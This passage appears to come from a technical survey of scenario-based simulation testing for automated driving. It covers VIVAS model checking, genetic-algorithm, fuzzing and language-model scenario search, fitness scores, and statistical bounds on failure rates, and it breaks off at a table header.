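| | Left lane | Ego vehicle's lane | Right lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Beside | 4 | ego vehicle | 5 |
| Behind | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The grid moves with the ego vehicle, and the boundaries ahead of it also depend on its braking distance, v² / (2 × 4.6). At 5 m/s the braking distance is 2.7 metres, and cell 1 extends from 9.7 to 23.7 metres ahead. A scenario consists of two successive arrangements of the other cars on this grid. For each scenario, VIVAS gives the model checker a statement of the form

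¬F(car1 = A₁ ∧ car2 = A₂ ∧ X F(car1 = B₁ ∧ car2 = B₂))

The symbol ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", F means "eventually" and X means "next". The formula means that the cars never occupy cells A₁ and A₂ at one moment and cells B₁ and B₂ later. With A₁ = 1, A₂ = 5 and B₁ = B₂ = 2, a counterexample is a run in which car 1 is ahead of the ego vehicle on the left while car 2 is alongside it on the right, and both later drive in front of it in its lane. The model checker computes the speeds and lane changes in between.

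Two cars that can each occupy any of eight cells at each of two moments give 8⁴ = 4,096 scenarios, and every further car would multiply that number by 64. Goyal and colleagues selected 144 that they considered interesting, partly by removing symmetrical cases. Removing scenarios that differ only by swapping the two cars or mirroring left and right would still leave about a thousand, so much of the reduction must have come from their judgement. All later percentages refer to these 144.

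The checker generated 142 of the 144 scenarios within a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The other two needed a higher limit and took up to 1,300 seconds. Abstract coverage, the share of the chosen scenarios for which the model has a run, was therefore 100%. Goyal and colleagues used bounded model checking, in which a constraint solver looks for a violating run of a given length and then tries longer ones. This works well for finding runs, but a search that runs out of time does not show that a scenario is impossible.

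### From 144 model runs to 1,728 simulations

VIVAS converts each counterexample into a script for the CARLA simulator. A script might make one car drive 2.6 metres at 3 m/s, change to the left lane at 2 m/s and then stand still for a second. The ego vehicle gets only a starting point and a destination 200 metres ahead, and the driving agent decides how to get there.

Goyal and colleagues ran each scenario in 12 variants, combining four kinds of weather and light with three starting positions for the other cars: 4 metres behind the ego vehicle, level with it, or 4 metres ahead. The weather affected only what the cameras recorded, because rain in CARLA does not make the road slippery. With 144 scenarios, this came to 1,728 runs per agent. At five to ten minutes each, the runs would take six to twelve days on one computer, so simulation usually took longer than model checking.

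The four agents tested were Interfuser, TF++, TCP and LAV, which were then among the top six on CARLA's public leaderboard. All four use machine learning for perception and planning. A scenario counts as achieved in the table if it occurred in at least one of its 12 variants.

| Agent | Scenarios achieved, of 144 | Runs that followed the scenario, of 1,728 | Runs with a crash | Crash runs that followed the scenario |
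|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interfuser | 90 (63%) | 816 (47%) | 253 | 81 |
| TF++ | 86 (60%) | 610 (35%) | 228 | 85 |
| TCP | 64 (44%) | 235 (14%) | 19 | 1 |
| LAV | 35 (24%) | 231 (13%) | 222 | 18 |

Abstract coverage was thus 100%, but achieved coverage was between 24% and 63%. Even the counting rule is generous, since a scenario counts as achieved if one of its 12 variants succeeds, and adding variants can only raise the figure. An earlier version of the experiment, reported in *Automatic Generation of Scenarios for System-level Simulation-based Verification of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023), tested Interfuser with three variants per scenario and grid cells of fixed size, and achieved 81 of the 144 scenarios. The later version used nine more variants per scenario and a better-fitting grid, and achieved only nine more scenarios.

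### Why many of the scenarios did not occur

The scripts assume that the ego vehicle cruises at a constant 5 m/s, but the agents' speed varied by up to 1 m/s in either direction. The other cars follow instructions such as "drive 20 metres, then change lanes", regardless of where the ego vehicle is. After ten seconds at 4 m/s, the ego vehicle would be 10 metres behind its expected position, and a car that should be beside it could be well ahead. Instructions relative to the ego vehicle would reduce the problem, but CARLA's scenario tool had no suitable commands.

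Vehicle dynamics differed even more. Cars in CARLA accelerated at up to 12 m/s², compared with at most 5.6 m/s² in the model, and braked at up to 15 m/s² instead of 4.6 m/s². The values also varied between types of car, and some of the scripted cars hit each other while changing lanes. The simulator is not necessarily more realistic than the model, since a car accelerating at 12 m/s² would go from rest to 100 km/h in 2.3 seconds.

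The agents' driving behaviour explains much of the difference between them. TCP stopped whenever another car came alongside, and it failed to reach its destination in 1,020 runs. LAV sometimes changed lanes as soon as a run began, although the model assumes that the ego vehicle never leaves its lane. As with STADA, coverage depends on how the agent drives, so developers have to measure coverage again after updating the agent.

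The task is easier when the tool also controls the ego vehicle, as in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026). RoadLogic takes a scenario that an engineer has written in OpenSCENARIO DSL, a language for abstract scenarios, converts it into a state machine and computes a plan with waypoints for every car. A motion planner then drives the cars along the waypoints, and a monitor rejects any run that does not match the original description. In a test of seven scenarios with ten runs each, all 70 runs matched. But an independent agent under test would not follow waypoints chosen to produce the scenario.

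RoadLogic also showed that letting a solver choose the details can limit variety. Successive solutions were often nearly identical because the solver usually changed only the last step of the previous plan. When Bartocci and colleagues sampled distances and other parameters at random before running the solver, the runs became much more varied, but some no longer matched the scenario and others timed out. VIVAS takes a single counterexample for each scenario, so its 12 variants all start from one arbitrary choice of speeds and distances and barely explore the scenario, even when it is achieved.

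### Four verdicts and an inaccurate ego model

After each run, the VIVAS monitor checks whether the intended scenario occurred and whether the ego vehicle satisfied the safety property, which gives four possible verdicts. For collisions, the safety property is G(¬crash), where G means "always".

| | No crash | Crash |
|---|---|---|
| Intended scenario occurred | Pass in a relevant test | Failure in a relevant test |
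| Intended scenario did not occur | Good behaviour in an unplanned situation | Failure in an unplanned situation |

Only runs in the upper row count towards achieved coverage. Runs in the lower row may still interest an engineer, and a large number of them suggests that the model needs refinement.

The monitor remains sound when the ego model is inaccurate, because VIVAS builds the monitor from the property and the model of the surroundings and applies it to what happened in the simulator. A poor ego model wastes simulation time on scripts that do not produce the intended scenario, but it cannot cause a crash to be recorded as a pass or a scenario to be counted when it did not occur. A proof of safety would require an ego model that includes every possible behaviour of the real agent. Goyal and colleagues consider that extremely difficult to ensure for components that rely on machine learning.

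The verdicts depend on how simulator positions are translated into grid cells. The model treats cars as points, but the simulated cars have length, so Goyal and colleagues enlarged each cell by 3 metres at both ends for the check. A run can therefore count as following the scenario even if a car was slightly outside the model checker's cell. They also counted only collisions with a car in front and ignored those in which another vehicle hit the ego vehicle from behind.

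For Interfuser, the monitor assigned only 81 of the 253 crash runs to the upper row. The other 172 crashes happened in unplanned situations. They may reveal real faults, but they provide no evidence about the scenarios that were meant to be tested. The 81 relevant crashes came from 32 scenarios.

Small changes in the other cars' starting positions had a large effect on the number of crashes. Of Interfuser's 253 crashes, 160 occurred when they started 4 metres behind the ego vehicle, and only 38 when they started 4 metres ahead. Cars that started further back cut in more closely. Goyal and colleagues had varied the starting positions to compensate for the mismatch between model and simulator, but this affected the crash count more than the weather did. Clear noon, which should have been the easiest condition for the cameras, produced the most crashes.

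One of the relevant crashes happened on a rainy night, in the scenario where both cars end up in front of the ego vehicle. Car 1 moved into the middle lane from the left, and Interfuser located it correctly. Car 2 then cut in from the right at close range. The recorded data show that the agent was still pressing the accelerator at 75% when car 2 was already in its lane, and that it braked only after the collision. The same scenario caused no crash in the other three weather conditions, and this difference helps an engineer look for a cause.

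All four agents had a top speed of 5 m/s (18 km/h), so the experiment provides little evidence about driving at highway speed. The modelled ego vehicle needs 2.7 metres to brake to a stop from 5 m/s and would need 98 metres from 30 m/s. Testing at the higher speed would require changes to the grid, the scripts and the 200-metre route.

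## How search finds dangerous scenarios

Search-based testing uses the results of earlier simulations to choose the next scenarios, often with a genetic algorithm, which creates new scenarios from the most dangerous ones found so far. VIVAS instead fixed its 144 scenarios before the first simulation, so a near-crash in one run did not affect what it ran next.

### One generation of a genetic algorithm

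This example uses the cut-in from the opening section, with the same ranges but only three parameters: the ego vehicle's speed, car B's speed and the gap when B enters the lane. All values below are invented. To keep the arithmetic simple, the imaginary driving system holds its speed for half a second after B enters the lane, then brakes at 8 m/s².

Each scenario becomes a list of numbers, such as (30, 22, 24). The list is called the scenario's chromosome, and each number is called a gene. The program draws a first population of four scenarios at random, simulates them and records the smallest TTC in each run. A lower TTC is better for the search.

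| Scenario | Ego speed (m/s) | Car B's speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | Smallest TTC (s) | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 22 | 24 | 2.5 | random |
| 2 | 28 | 26 | 40 | 19.5 | random |
| 3 | 32 | 24 | 36 | 4.0 | random |
| 4 | 27 | 25 | 10 | 4.5 | random |
| 5 | 30 | 22 | 10 | 0.7 | crossover |
| 6 | 27 | 21 | 24 | 3.5 | crossover and mutation |

To select parents, the program draws two scenarios at random and keeps the one with the smaller TTC. Suppose it compares scenario 1 with 3 and keeps 1, then compares 2 with 4 and keeps 4. Scenario 4 becomes a parent even though scenario 3 had a lower TTC. This randomness preserves some variety.

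Crossover exchanges genes between the parents. Here it swaps their gaps, which gives (30, 22, 10) and (27, 25, 24). Mutation then changes a gene at random, in this case car B's speed in the second child, from 25 to 21 m/s. The program simulates both children and keeps the best four of the six scenarios, dropping scenarios 2 and 4.

After six simulations, the smallest TTC has fallen from 2.5 to 0.7 seconds. Crossover combined the high closing speed of scenario 1 with the short gap of scenario 4. Mutation helped too, since scenario 6 would otherwise have had a TTC of 11.5 seconds.

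The cycle repeats until a stopping rule applies. *Performance Comparison of Two Search-Based Testing Strategies for ADAS System Validation* stopped the search when the TTC fell below a threshold or the iterations reached a limit. Its genetic algorithm found critical scenarios in fewer runs than random testing or simulated annealing, which changes one scenario at a time and sometimes accepts a worse one. Testers who want many different failures let the search continue after the first crash.

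Chromosomes in published tools are usually longer. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) encodes a speed and a manoeuvre for each of the other cars at every second, so a 30-second scenario with two other cars has 120 genes. Populations can be very small because simulation is slow. Each test in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) took about two minutes, and the search used populations of five, with a crossover rate of 0.8 and a mutation rate of 0.2.

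### Choosing the score

The simplest fitness function is the smallest distance between the ego vehicle and any other road user. It works for cars, cyclists and pedestrians, but a truck driving safely in the next lane can get the same score as a near-collision. Time to collision (TTC) takes speed into account, but *From Particles to Perils* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that it becomes undefined or unstable in common situations, such as when two road users are not approaching each other or when a car merges from the side.

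Another option is to compare the available space with the braking distance. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *AV-FUZZER*, define a safety potential

δ = d_safe − d_stop

where d_safe is how far the vehicle can travel without hitting anything, and d_stop is how far it travels before stopping at the maximum comfortable deceleration. A car at 20 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50 metres. If it has only 40 metres of free road, δ is −10 metres.

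Distance and TTC both reach zero in a crash, so they cannot rank one crash above another. *Diverse Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles* (Javanmardi, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) uses impact speed to rank crashes instead. The score is minus the smallest distance if there is no collision, and half the relative speed at impact if there is one. A 2-metre miss therefore scores −2, a crash at 4 m/s scores 2, and a crash at 12 m/s scores 6.

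Collisions are only one kind of failure, and traffic rules are harder to turn into a score because a car either crosses a solid line or does not. *DriveFuzz* uses rules of this kind as oracles but guides its search with measures of driving quality, computed from the vehicle's physical state. Temporal logic offers a more general solution, because any formula built from numerical conditions has a robustness value. The value is positive if the formula holds and negative if the run violates it, and its size is the margin. For a condition such as "gap ≥ 5 m", the robustness ρ at time t is the gap at that moment minus 5. The definitions for "and" and "always" are

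ρ(φ and ψ, t) = min(ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t))

ρ(always φ, t) = the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over all moments t′ from t onwards

The robustness of "and" is the lower of its two conditions' values. "Always" takes the lowest value over time, and "eventually" takes the highest. The search looks for a scenario with robustness below zero.

Another example, again with invented values, uses the requirement "always (gap ≥ 5 m and lane offset ≤ 1 m)" over three moments. The lane offset is the ego vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane.

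| Moment | Gap (m) | Gap margin | Lane offset (m) | Offset margin | Robustness of "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 7 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 9 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The robustness of the whole formula is 0.5, the lowest value in the last column.

### How a score stalls the search

In the same example, suppose a mutation shrinks the gap at moment 2 from 7 to 6 metres. The situation becomes more dangerous, but the robustness stays at 0.5 because the lane offset still determines the minimum, so the algorithm does not rank the new scenario above the old one. Dividing each margin by its limit solves the problem in this case, because the gap then determines the minimum and the robustness falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The choice of scale therefore affects which kind of violation the search moves towards.

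A score based only on collisions is the same for almost every scenario. If one random scenario in 500 ends in a crash, the other 499 have equal scores, and choosing parents among them is no better than guessing. Liang and colleagues rejected collision-only training because most runs end without a crash but many contain informative near misses.

A search guided by a graded score can still get stuck on one type of collision. Chen and colleagues plotted the collisions that AV-Fuzzer, a tool by Li, Li and colleagues, found over 100 consecutive search steps, and most were of a single type. The search kept selecting scenarios that already came close to a crash, and the new scenarios it derived from them were similar. A distance score rejects a scenario in which another car crosses the ego vehicle's path five seconds before the ego vehicle arrives, because the two never come close. But if that car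 approached slightly more slowly, it could cause a different type of collision.

AV-Fuzzer has a partial remedy. When the scores stop improving, it generates a large set of random scenarios and restarts from those that differ most from everything it has tried.

### Other ways to search

Testers can give each aspect of danger its own objective instead of combining them all in a weighted sum. A multi-objective algorithm then discards a scenario only if another is at least as dangerous on every objective and more dangerous on at least one. It can therefore keep a run with a large gap and a red-light violation as well as one with a small gap and no violation.

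If simulation slows the search too much, a surrogate model can replace some of the runs. This is a fast statistical model, often a neural network, that learns from completed runs to predict the scores of new scenarios. The search can then assess thousands of candidates and simulate only the most promising, but a wrong prediction can cause it to miss a real failure. *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) combines a neural network with evolutionary search. Retraining the driving controller on the violations found this way reduced the number of violations.

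Bayesian optimisation uses a surrogate that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. It suits problems with few parameters and runs that take a lot of computing time. One common rule selects the scenario with the lowest value of μ − κσ, where μ is the predicted TTC, σ is the uncertainty and κ is a constant. With κ = 2, a scenario predicted at 3.0 ± 1.0 seconds scores 1.0, and one predicted at 2.0 ± 0.2 seconds scores 1.6. The program would run the first, because its actual TTC might be much lower than predicted.

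Fuzzing comes from software security, where testers repeatedly alter program inputs and watch for misbehaviour. It is useful for exploring small variations of a promising case, and many driving fuzzers use a genetic algorithm to choose which cases to alter. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests the planner of Baidu's open-source driving system Apollo and derives its starting cases from the planner's structure. Kim and colleagues extracted 80 possible transitions between driving situations, such as from following a lane to stopping at a sign. They combined the 30 they could test with 32 behaviours of another car to obtain 712 starting scenarios. Fuzzing expanded these to 20,635 tests, of which 520 revealed hazardous behaviour that manual analysis traced to 15 causes.

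One of those causes was a condition in Apollo that allowed a lane change only if the centres of the two lanes were less than 3.8 metres apart. On the test map they were 3.88 metres apart, so the car stayed in its lane and never reached its destination. A TTC score would not have guided a search towards this failure. SafePlanner's score also includes the car's lane offset and heading, and its oracles detect cars that get stuck or fail their mission.

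Reinforcement learning suits traffic that should react during a run. The other road users become learning agents that choose an action at each step and receive a reward, for example for getting closer to the ego vehicle. This avoids the rigid scripts that failed so often in VIVAS, but the agents must be trained first. Liang and colleagues trained theirs for 1,000 simulated episodes on each map, and they acknowledge that the resulting manoeuvres may be implausible.

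Search that rewards variety helps when engineers want a broad set of failures. Javanmardi and colleagues group similar scenarios into "species" and preserve each group so that one kind of crash cannot dominate the population. They measure similarity by angles that describe how the vehicles are positioned at the most dangerous moment, because scenarios with very different starting speeds and positions can seem diverse but lead to the same crash.

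### From early multi-objective work to two-stage search

In 2016, Ben Abdessalem, Nejati, Briand and Stifter combined multi-objective search with neural-network surrogates to test driver-assistance systems. In 2018, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues searched for failures that arise when several driving functions interact.

In 2020, AV-Fuzzer used a genetic algorithm to test the complete Apollo system. Whenever the algorithm found a scenario with low safety potential, a local fuzzer explored close variants of it. In the same search time, AV-Fuzzer found 13 critical scenarios, adaptive stress testing found five, and random fuzzing found one. Li, Li and colleagues sorted the 13 into five types. AV-Fuzzer found all five types within 20 hours, whereas existing methods found at most two in 200 hours.

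Later tools were designed to produce more varied scenarios. *MOSAT* (2022) searches with several objectives and builds scenarios from "motifs", sequences of manoeuvres that are likely to challenge a driving system. *scenoRITA* lets the search change every property of an obstacle, uses five oracles to detect safety violations and driving that could cause motion sickness, and removes duplicate tests.

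Chen and colleagues address AV-Fuzzer's repetitive collisions by searching first for conflicts, which occur when two vehicles reach the same place within 3 seconds of each other. The fitness function for this stage is the number of conflicts in a run. If two vehicles reach the same place up to 15 seconds apart, a mutation raises or lowers the other car's speed by 1 m/s over the whole approach to bring the arrival times closer together. This makes a run in which the other car crosses five seconds early a good starting point for the search.

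After five rounds, the scenario with the most conflicts goes to a second stage that tries to turn them into crashes, with the score

F = average of (3 − Δtᵢ) + (3 − Δt_min)

Δtᵢ is the difference between the two arrival times in conflict i, and Δt_min is the smallest such difference. For two conflicts with differences of 1 and 2 seconds, F is 1.5 + 2 = 3.5.

Chen and colleagues compared a new method with AV-Fuzzer and MOSAT by testing Apollo 7.0 on a straight road with two other cars. Each method had 1,600 search steps and three repetitions. The table gives averages, and its last two rows are for simplified versions of the new method.

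| Method | Collisions | Types of collision | Steps to first collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage search | 310 | 11 | 12 |
| MOSAT | 266 | 9 | 7 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 302 | 5 | 13 |
| Second stage only | 197 | 7 | – |
| Second stage only, random mutations | 123 | 4 | – |

The two-stage search and AV-Fuzzer produced almost the same number of collisions, but the two-stage search found more than twice as many types of collision. Its lead over MOSAT is less certain, because its three runs found 9, 12 and 11 types, while MOSAT's best run found 10. MOSAT also found its first collision sooner, so it might be the better choice when testing time is short.

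### Particles that attract and repel

Liang and colleagues use a different method to prevent the search from collapsing onto one type of failure. Their tool, PtoP, chooses the starting positions of the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians around the ego vehicle, and a separate online method controls how they move during the run. A neural network trained on earlier runs predicts the hazard h of each road user's position, on a scale from 0 to 1. Positions with high predicted hazard become "particles", and Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD) moves each particle xᵢ in the direction

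average over all particles j of [k(xⱼ, xᵢ) · τ∇h(xⱼ) + β∇k(xⱼ, xᵢ)]

Here ∇h points towards higher predicted hazard, and k is a similarity measure that is larger for particles that are closer together. The first term moves particles in the direction of higher predicted hazard, the second pushes them apart, and the constants τ and β set the balance. When Liang and colleagues raised τ from 1 to 5, the particles collapsed into a single cluster.

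An experiment on Apollo 8.0 in the CARLA simulator compared PtoP with three other methods, with 400 runs per map and four repetitions. Each scenario contained 20 other road users. Violations included collisions, crossing solid lines, running red lights and stopping without reason. On the small-town map, PtoP caused a violation in 23.06% of runs, compared with 21.00% for KING, which adjusts trajectories using gradients, 19.38% for MOSAT, and 18.06% for GARL, which uses reinforcement learning.

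The headline improvement of "up to 27.68%" is the relative difference between 23.06% and 18.06%, an absolute gain of five percentage points. The lead over KING on this map was not statistically significant. Liang and colleagues had to adapt GARL from a method for testing drone landings, so the comparison may understate what a version designed for cars could do.

### Searching for differences between two versions

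Many developers need to know whether an update has made their system worse. Yousefizadeh and colleagues' tool, CoCoMagic, searches for scenarios in which two versions behave differently. It uses metamorphic relations, which state how behaviour should change when the scenario changes, such as "if a pedestrian appears ahead, the ego vehicle should slow down". This avoids the need for a full definition of correct driving. CoCoMagic scores each scenario by how much the two versions differ in the severity of their violations of these relations.

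CoCoMagic evolves two populations together, one of scenarios and one of changes to apply to them. It pairs members of each population with selected members of the other and scores each member by its best pairing. This divides a large search space into two smaller ones.

Yousefizadeh and colleagues compared the original Interfuser with a version retrained on additional data. They ran each search ten times, with 500 simulations per run. CoCoMagic found one case in which a pedestrian stood on a crossing in the rain. The original version stopped at a safe distance, but the retrained one passed close to the pedestrian without slowing enough.

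The average severity score was 1.55 for CoCoMagic, 1.11 for random search and 1.01 for a standard genetic algorithm. The standard algorithm's cases were therefore no more severe on average than those from random search. However, it found more distinct cases than CoCoMagic when the experimenters accepted milder cases and required large differences between them.

Starting from recorded driving situations and penalising departures from them made the tests more realistic (47% closer to the recordings), but reduced the number of distinct cases by 34% and their average severity by 35%.

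### Language models in the loop

A language model can generate scenarios in place of crossover and mutation. *PlannerForge* (2026) lists several generators of this kind, including LLM-attacker, which optimises the paths of attacking cars in a closed loop with the simulator. In *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026), a small "student" model writes ten scenarios per round. Each scenario gives two cars a sequence of speeds and positions on a grid around the ego vehicle. The next prompt includes the results of recent runs. If the collision rate and the time until collision stop improving, a stronger "teacher" model generates a new strategy.

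The system under test was CARLA's built-in Traffic Manager, which is much simpler than Apollo. Over ten runs of 45 rounds at each of two speed settings, 90.8% of the scenarios ended in a collision. The rate was 79.1% for PAFOT, a genetic algorithm on the same kind of grid, and 64.0% for ChatScene, which generates scenarios with a language model but without feedback. PAFOT found more collisions per simulated hour (179 against 136), but its results varied much more between runs.

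It remains unclear how much the teacher helps. In the first speed setting, 92.6% of the scenarios the student wrote without guidance led to a collision, compared with 90.8% of those written with guidance. The two groups are not directly comparable because the teacher intervened only when progress had stalled. Ghazal and colleagues also did not test a single model with the same feedback. By their rough criterion, about 60% of the collisions were avoidable.

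## What search can say about scenarios it did not run

*Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) points out that with almost all search methods, a tester who finds no failure cannot conclude that the system is safe, or even likely to be safe, and that this keeps such methods out of certification. Random sampling does support conclusions about scenarios that nobody ran, and some newer methods try to combine that advantage with the speed of a search.

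### Why an unsuccessful search proves little

Suppose a genetic algorithm tests 1,000 cut-ins, of which only the first 20 are random. If the most dangerous of those have short gaps and high speeds, most later runs will too, and the search may never reach a fault that appears only at low speed. The 1,000 runs are not exhaustive. They are also not independent, because earlier results determine which scenarios come next.

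*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition for tools that search for violations of temporal-logic requirements in models of cars, aircraft and other machines. These tools typically stop at the first violation. One of them, CRLFal, stops after 100 simulations if it has found none. Those 100 passes do not establish a failure rate, because CRLFal uses reinforcement learning to choose the inputs.

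An unsuccessful search may still be better evidence than the same number of random runs, provided its score guides it towards failures. But the tester cannot quantify that evidence without further assumptions about how the score varies between the tested scenarios.

### The 3/n bound for random sampling

Suppose a tester draws n scenarios independently from a fixed distribution, and the system passes all of them. Let p be the probability that it fails in a scenario drawn this way. One run passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

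(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. For 1,000 runs without a failure, the bound is 0.3%, or one failure in 333 scenarios. If the true rate were higher, the tester would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

The formula does not depend on the number of parameters, so the bound is the same for a cut-in with four parameters and a junction with four hundred. However, establishing a low failure rate takes many runs. A bound of one in a million takes 3 million runs, which would occupy a single simulator for 5.7 years at one minute each.

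The same formula applies to miles on the road. A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is below the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. That is far less than the 11.3 billion miles in the opening section, but a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would have only a 9% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death.

The bound holds only if the runs are independent, the software stays the same and the oracle detects every failure. It also applies only to the distribution from which the tester drew the scenarios. Suppose one in 10,000 cut-ins on real roads has a gap below 10 metres, and the ADS crashes in half of those and in no others. If the tester draws 1,000 cut-ins from real traffic, there is a 90% chance that none has such a short gap. The tester would then correctly report a failure rate below 0.3%. If the tester instead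 draws gaps evenly between 5 and 60 metres, about 91 runs will have a short gap and about 45 will end in a crash. Each result is correct for its own distribution, but only the first describes how often the system would fail on the road.

### Estimating rare failures with fewer runs

Importance sampling deliberately draws dangerous scenarios more often than they occur in traffic and then corrects for this. If f(x) is the probability of scenario x in traffic and q(x) its probability in the test, the estimated failure rate is

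p ≈ (1/n) × sum of f(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) over all failing runs

In the example above, the tester could give half of the 1,000 runs a short gap. About 250 would crash. Short gaps have a probability of 0.0001 in traffic and 0.5 in the test, so each crash counts as 0.0002 of a failure. The estimated failure rate is 250 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00005, or one failure in 20,000 cut-ins, which is the true rate. Ordinary random sampling would need almost 7 million runs to be equally precise.

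The gain depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose the ADS also crashes in one of every 10,000 cut-ins with a normal gap. The true failure rate would then be three times as high, but the 500 runs with normal gaps would have a 95% chance of missing this fault.

Subset simulation finds the failures itself, in stages, by splitting one small probability into a product of larger ones. The tester might run 1,000 cut-ins drawn from traffic and keep the 100 with the smallest TTC. The program makes small changes to these to generate 900 more, and accepts a change only if the TTC stays below the highest value among the 100. It also rejects some changes that make a scenario rarer in traffic, so that the dangerous scenarios in the new set keep the relative frequencies they have in real traffic. The next round starts from the most dangerous tenth of that set. If half of the 1,000 scenarios crash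 after four such reductions, the estimated failure rate is 0.1⁴ × 0.5 = 0.00005, from 4,600 runs.

The procedure resembles a genetic algorithm, but its acceptance rules make the result a probability. Like other searches guided by a score, it is unlikely to find a separate failing region in later rounds if an early round discards every scenario near it. The 4,600 runs would still take 16 days in a detailed simulator if each took five minutes. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) says that sampling methods for finding rare failures suit simulators that need little computation, and adds that testers usually choose the scenario parameters themselves instead of basing them on crash records.

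Both methods need a credible traffic distribution, especially for rare situations, where data are scarcest. If short gaps were ten times as common as the tester assumed, the importance-sampling estimate would be ten times too low, and running more simulations would not reveal the error. A set of 10,000 recorded cut-ins would contain about one such gap, which is too few to rule out a frequency several times higher.

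### Searching with a probabilistic guarantee

Part-X, the method of Pedrielli and colleagues, estimates how much of the parameter space leads to failures. It needs a requirement that gives each run a robustness value, which is negative when the run violates the requirement. Part-X starts with the whole parameter space as one region and simulates a few dozen points in it. It then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the robustness at untested points and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction.

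The program classifies a region as satisfying the requirement if even the pessimistic predictions are positive throughout it, and as violating the requirement if even the optimistic ones are negative. Otherwise it cuts the region in two along a randomly chosen parameter and repeats the process in each half. It continues to make some runs in classified regions and reopens a region if the new results contradict its classification. At the end, the tester has a map of satisfying, violating and undecided regions and an estimate of the failing volume.

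Pedrielli and colleagues tested this on mathematical functions with two parameters and on a simulated F-16 fighter jet with a system that automatically avoids hitting the ground. The jet tests had three parameters, the initial roll, pitch and yaw angles, and were run from different starting altitudes. They repeated each setting 50 times, with up to 5,000 simulations per repeat. From 2,300 feet, where failures were common enough to check the estimate, Part-X and uniform random sampling agreed on the failing volume to within about 1%. From 2,338.4 feet, random sampling found no failure, while Part-X found a failure in 4 of its 50 repeats.

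Neither method found a failure from a starting altitude of 2,350 feet. The lowest altitude in any Part-X run was 11.6 feet. The Gaussian process uses this margin, whereas under the 3/n bound the run would count only as a pass. The confidence interval for the failing volume still included small positive values as well as zero. Pedrielli and colleagues call that result inconclusive and leave the engineer to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

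The guarantee assumes that the parameter space is bounded, and that the robustness is bounded and varies smoothly within each of a number of regions. It also assumes that the settings controlling the smoothness of the Gaussian process are known, although in practice the program has to estimate them. The model can wrongly classify an area as safe if a narrow failing region lies between the tested points and nearby robustness values don't indicate it. Finally, the same scenario must always give the same result. The journal version of *Part-X* (Pedrielli, Khandait and colleagues, 2023) still lists systems with random behaviour as future work.

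Three parameters are very few for describing traffic. The two-stage search in the previous section used 120 parameters to describe two other cars over 30 seconds. Cutting the range of each parameter once would create 2¹²⁰ regions, more than 10³⁶.

Li, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *QUANTIVA*, apply a related idea to Interfuser, one of the agents that VIVAS also tested in the CARLA simulator. They train a small neural network to predict a safety measure, such as the smallest distance to another vehicle, from the scenario's parameters. They then draw K independent scenarios and record the largest prediction error, λ. If

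K ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/η) + 1)

then, with confidence 1 − η, the error is at most λ in all but a fraction ε of scenarios. A verification tool for neural networks can check whether the predicted distance minus λ stays above the safety threshold everywhere. If it does, Interfuser is safe in at least a fraction 1 − ε of the scenarios. If it does not, the program divides the parameter space into cells and analyses them separately. The method certified five scenarios as safe and found three discrepancies in Interfuser's behaviour that ordinary safety testing would be unlikely to detect.

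For a guarantee that covers 99% of scenarios with 99.9% confidence, the formula requires 1,582 runs. Plain random sampling needs only 688 runs without a failure to support the same statement. The neural network is therefore useful for showing which parts of the parameter space are safe and which are not, but it does not reduce the number of runs needed for the overall guarantee. Like the 3/n bound, the guarantee requires independent samples from a chosen distribution. It also assumes that the simulator and the other road users behave deterministically.

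### How much of the failing region a search finds

Even a successful search may leave most of the failing region unexplored. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) examined this for multi-objective search in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?* Their theoretical argument is that with two objectives, the Pareto front (the set of best trade-offs between the objectives) is at most a curve, while the failing scenarios fill an area. An algorithm that converges on the front will therefore leave much of that area untested.

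They tested the argument on an industrial automated parking system in the Prescan simulator. In the scenario, a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle. They varied the car's speed (up to 3 m/s), the pedestrian's speed and when the pedestrian started walking. A run counted as a failure if the car came too close while moving faster than 1 m/s. A stricter definition required a smaller distance and a speed above 2 m/s.

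To locate the failures, Sorokin and colleagues first ran a regular grid of 25 × 25 × 25 = 15,625 scenarios, which took 43 hours. Of these, 558 failed under the broad definition and 62 under the strict one. They then gave each search method 2,000 runs and repeated this ten times. Their coverage measure is the average distance from each failing grid point to the nearest failure that the method found, so lower values are better. The measure counts every failure found during the search, including those far from the final front.

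NSGA-II is a widely used multi-objective genetic algorithm, and OMOPSO moves a swarm of candidate scenarios through the parameter space. The distances in the table are averages over ten repeats, but the failure counts come from one run of each method.

| Method | Distance, broad definition | Failures found | Distance, strict definition | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
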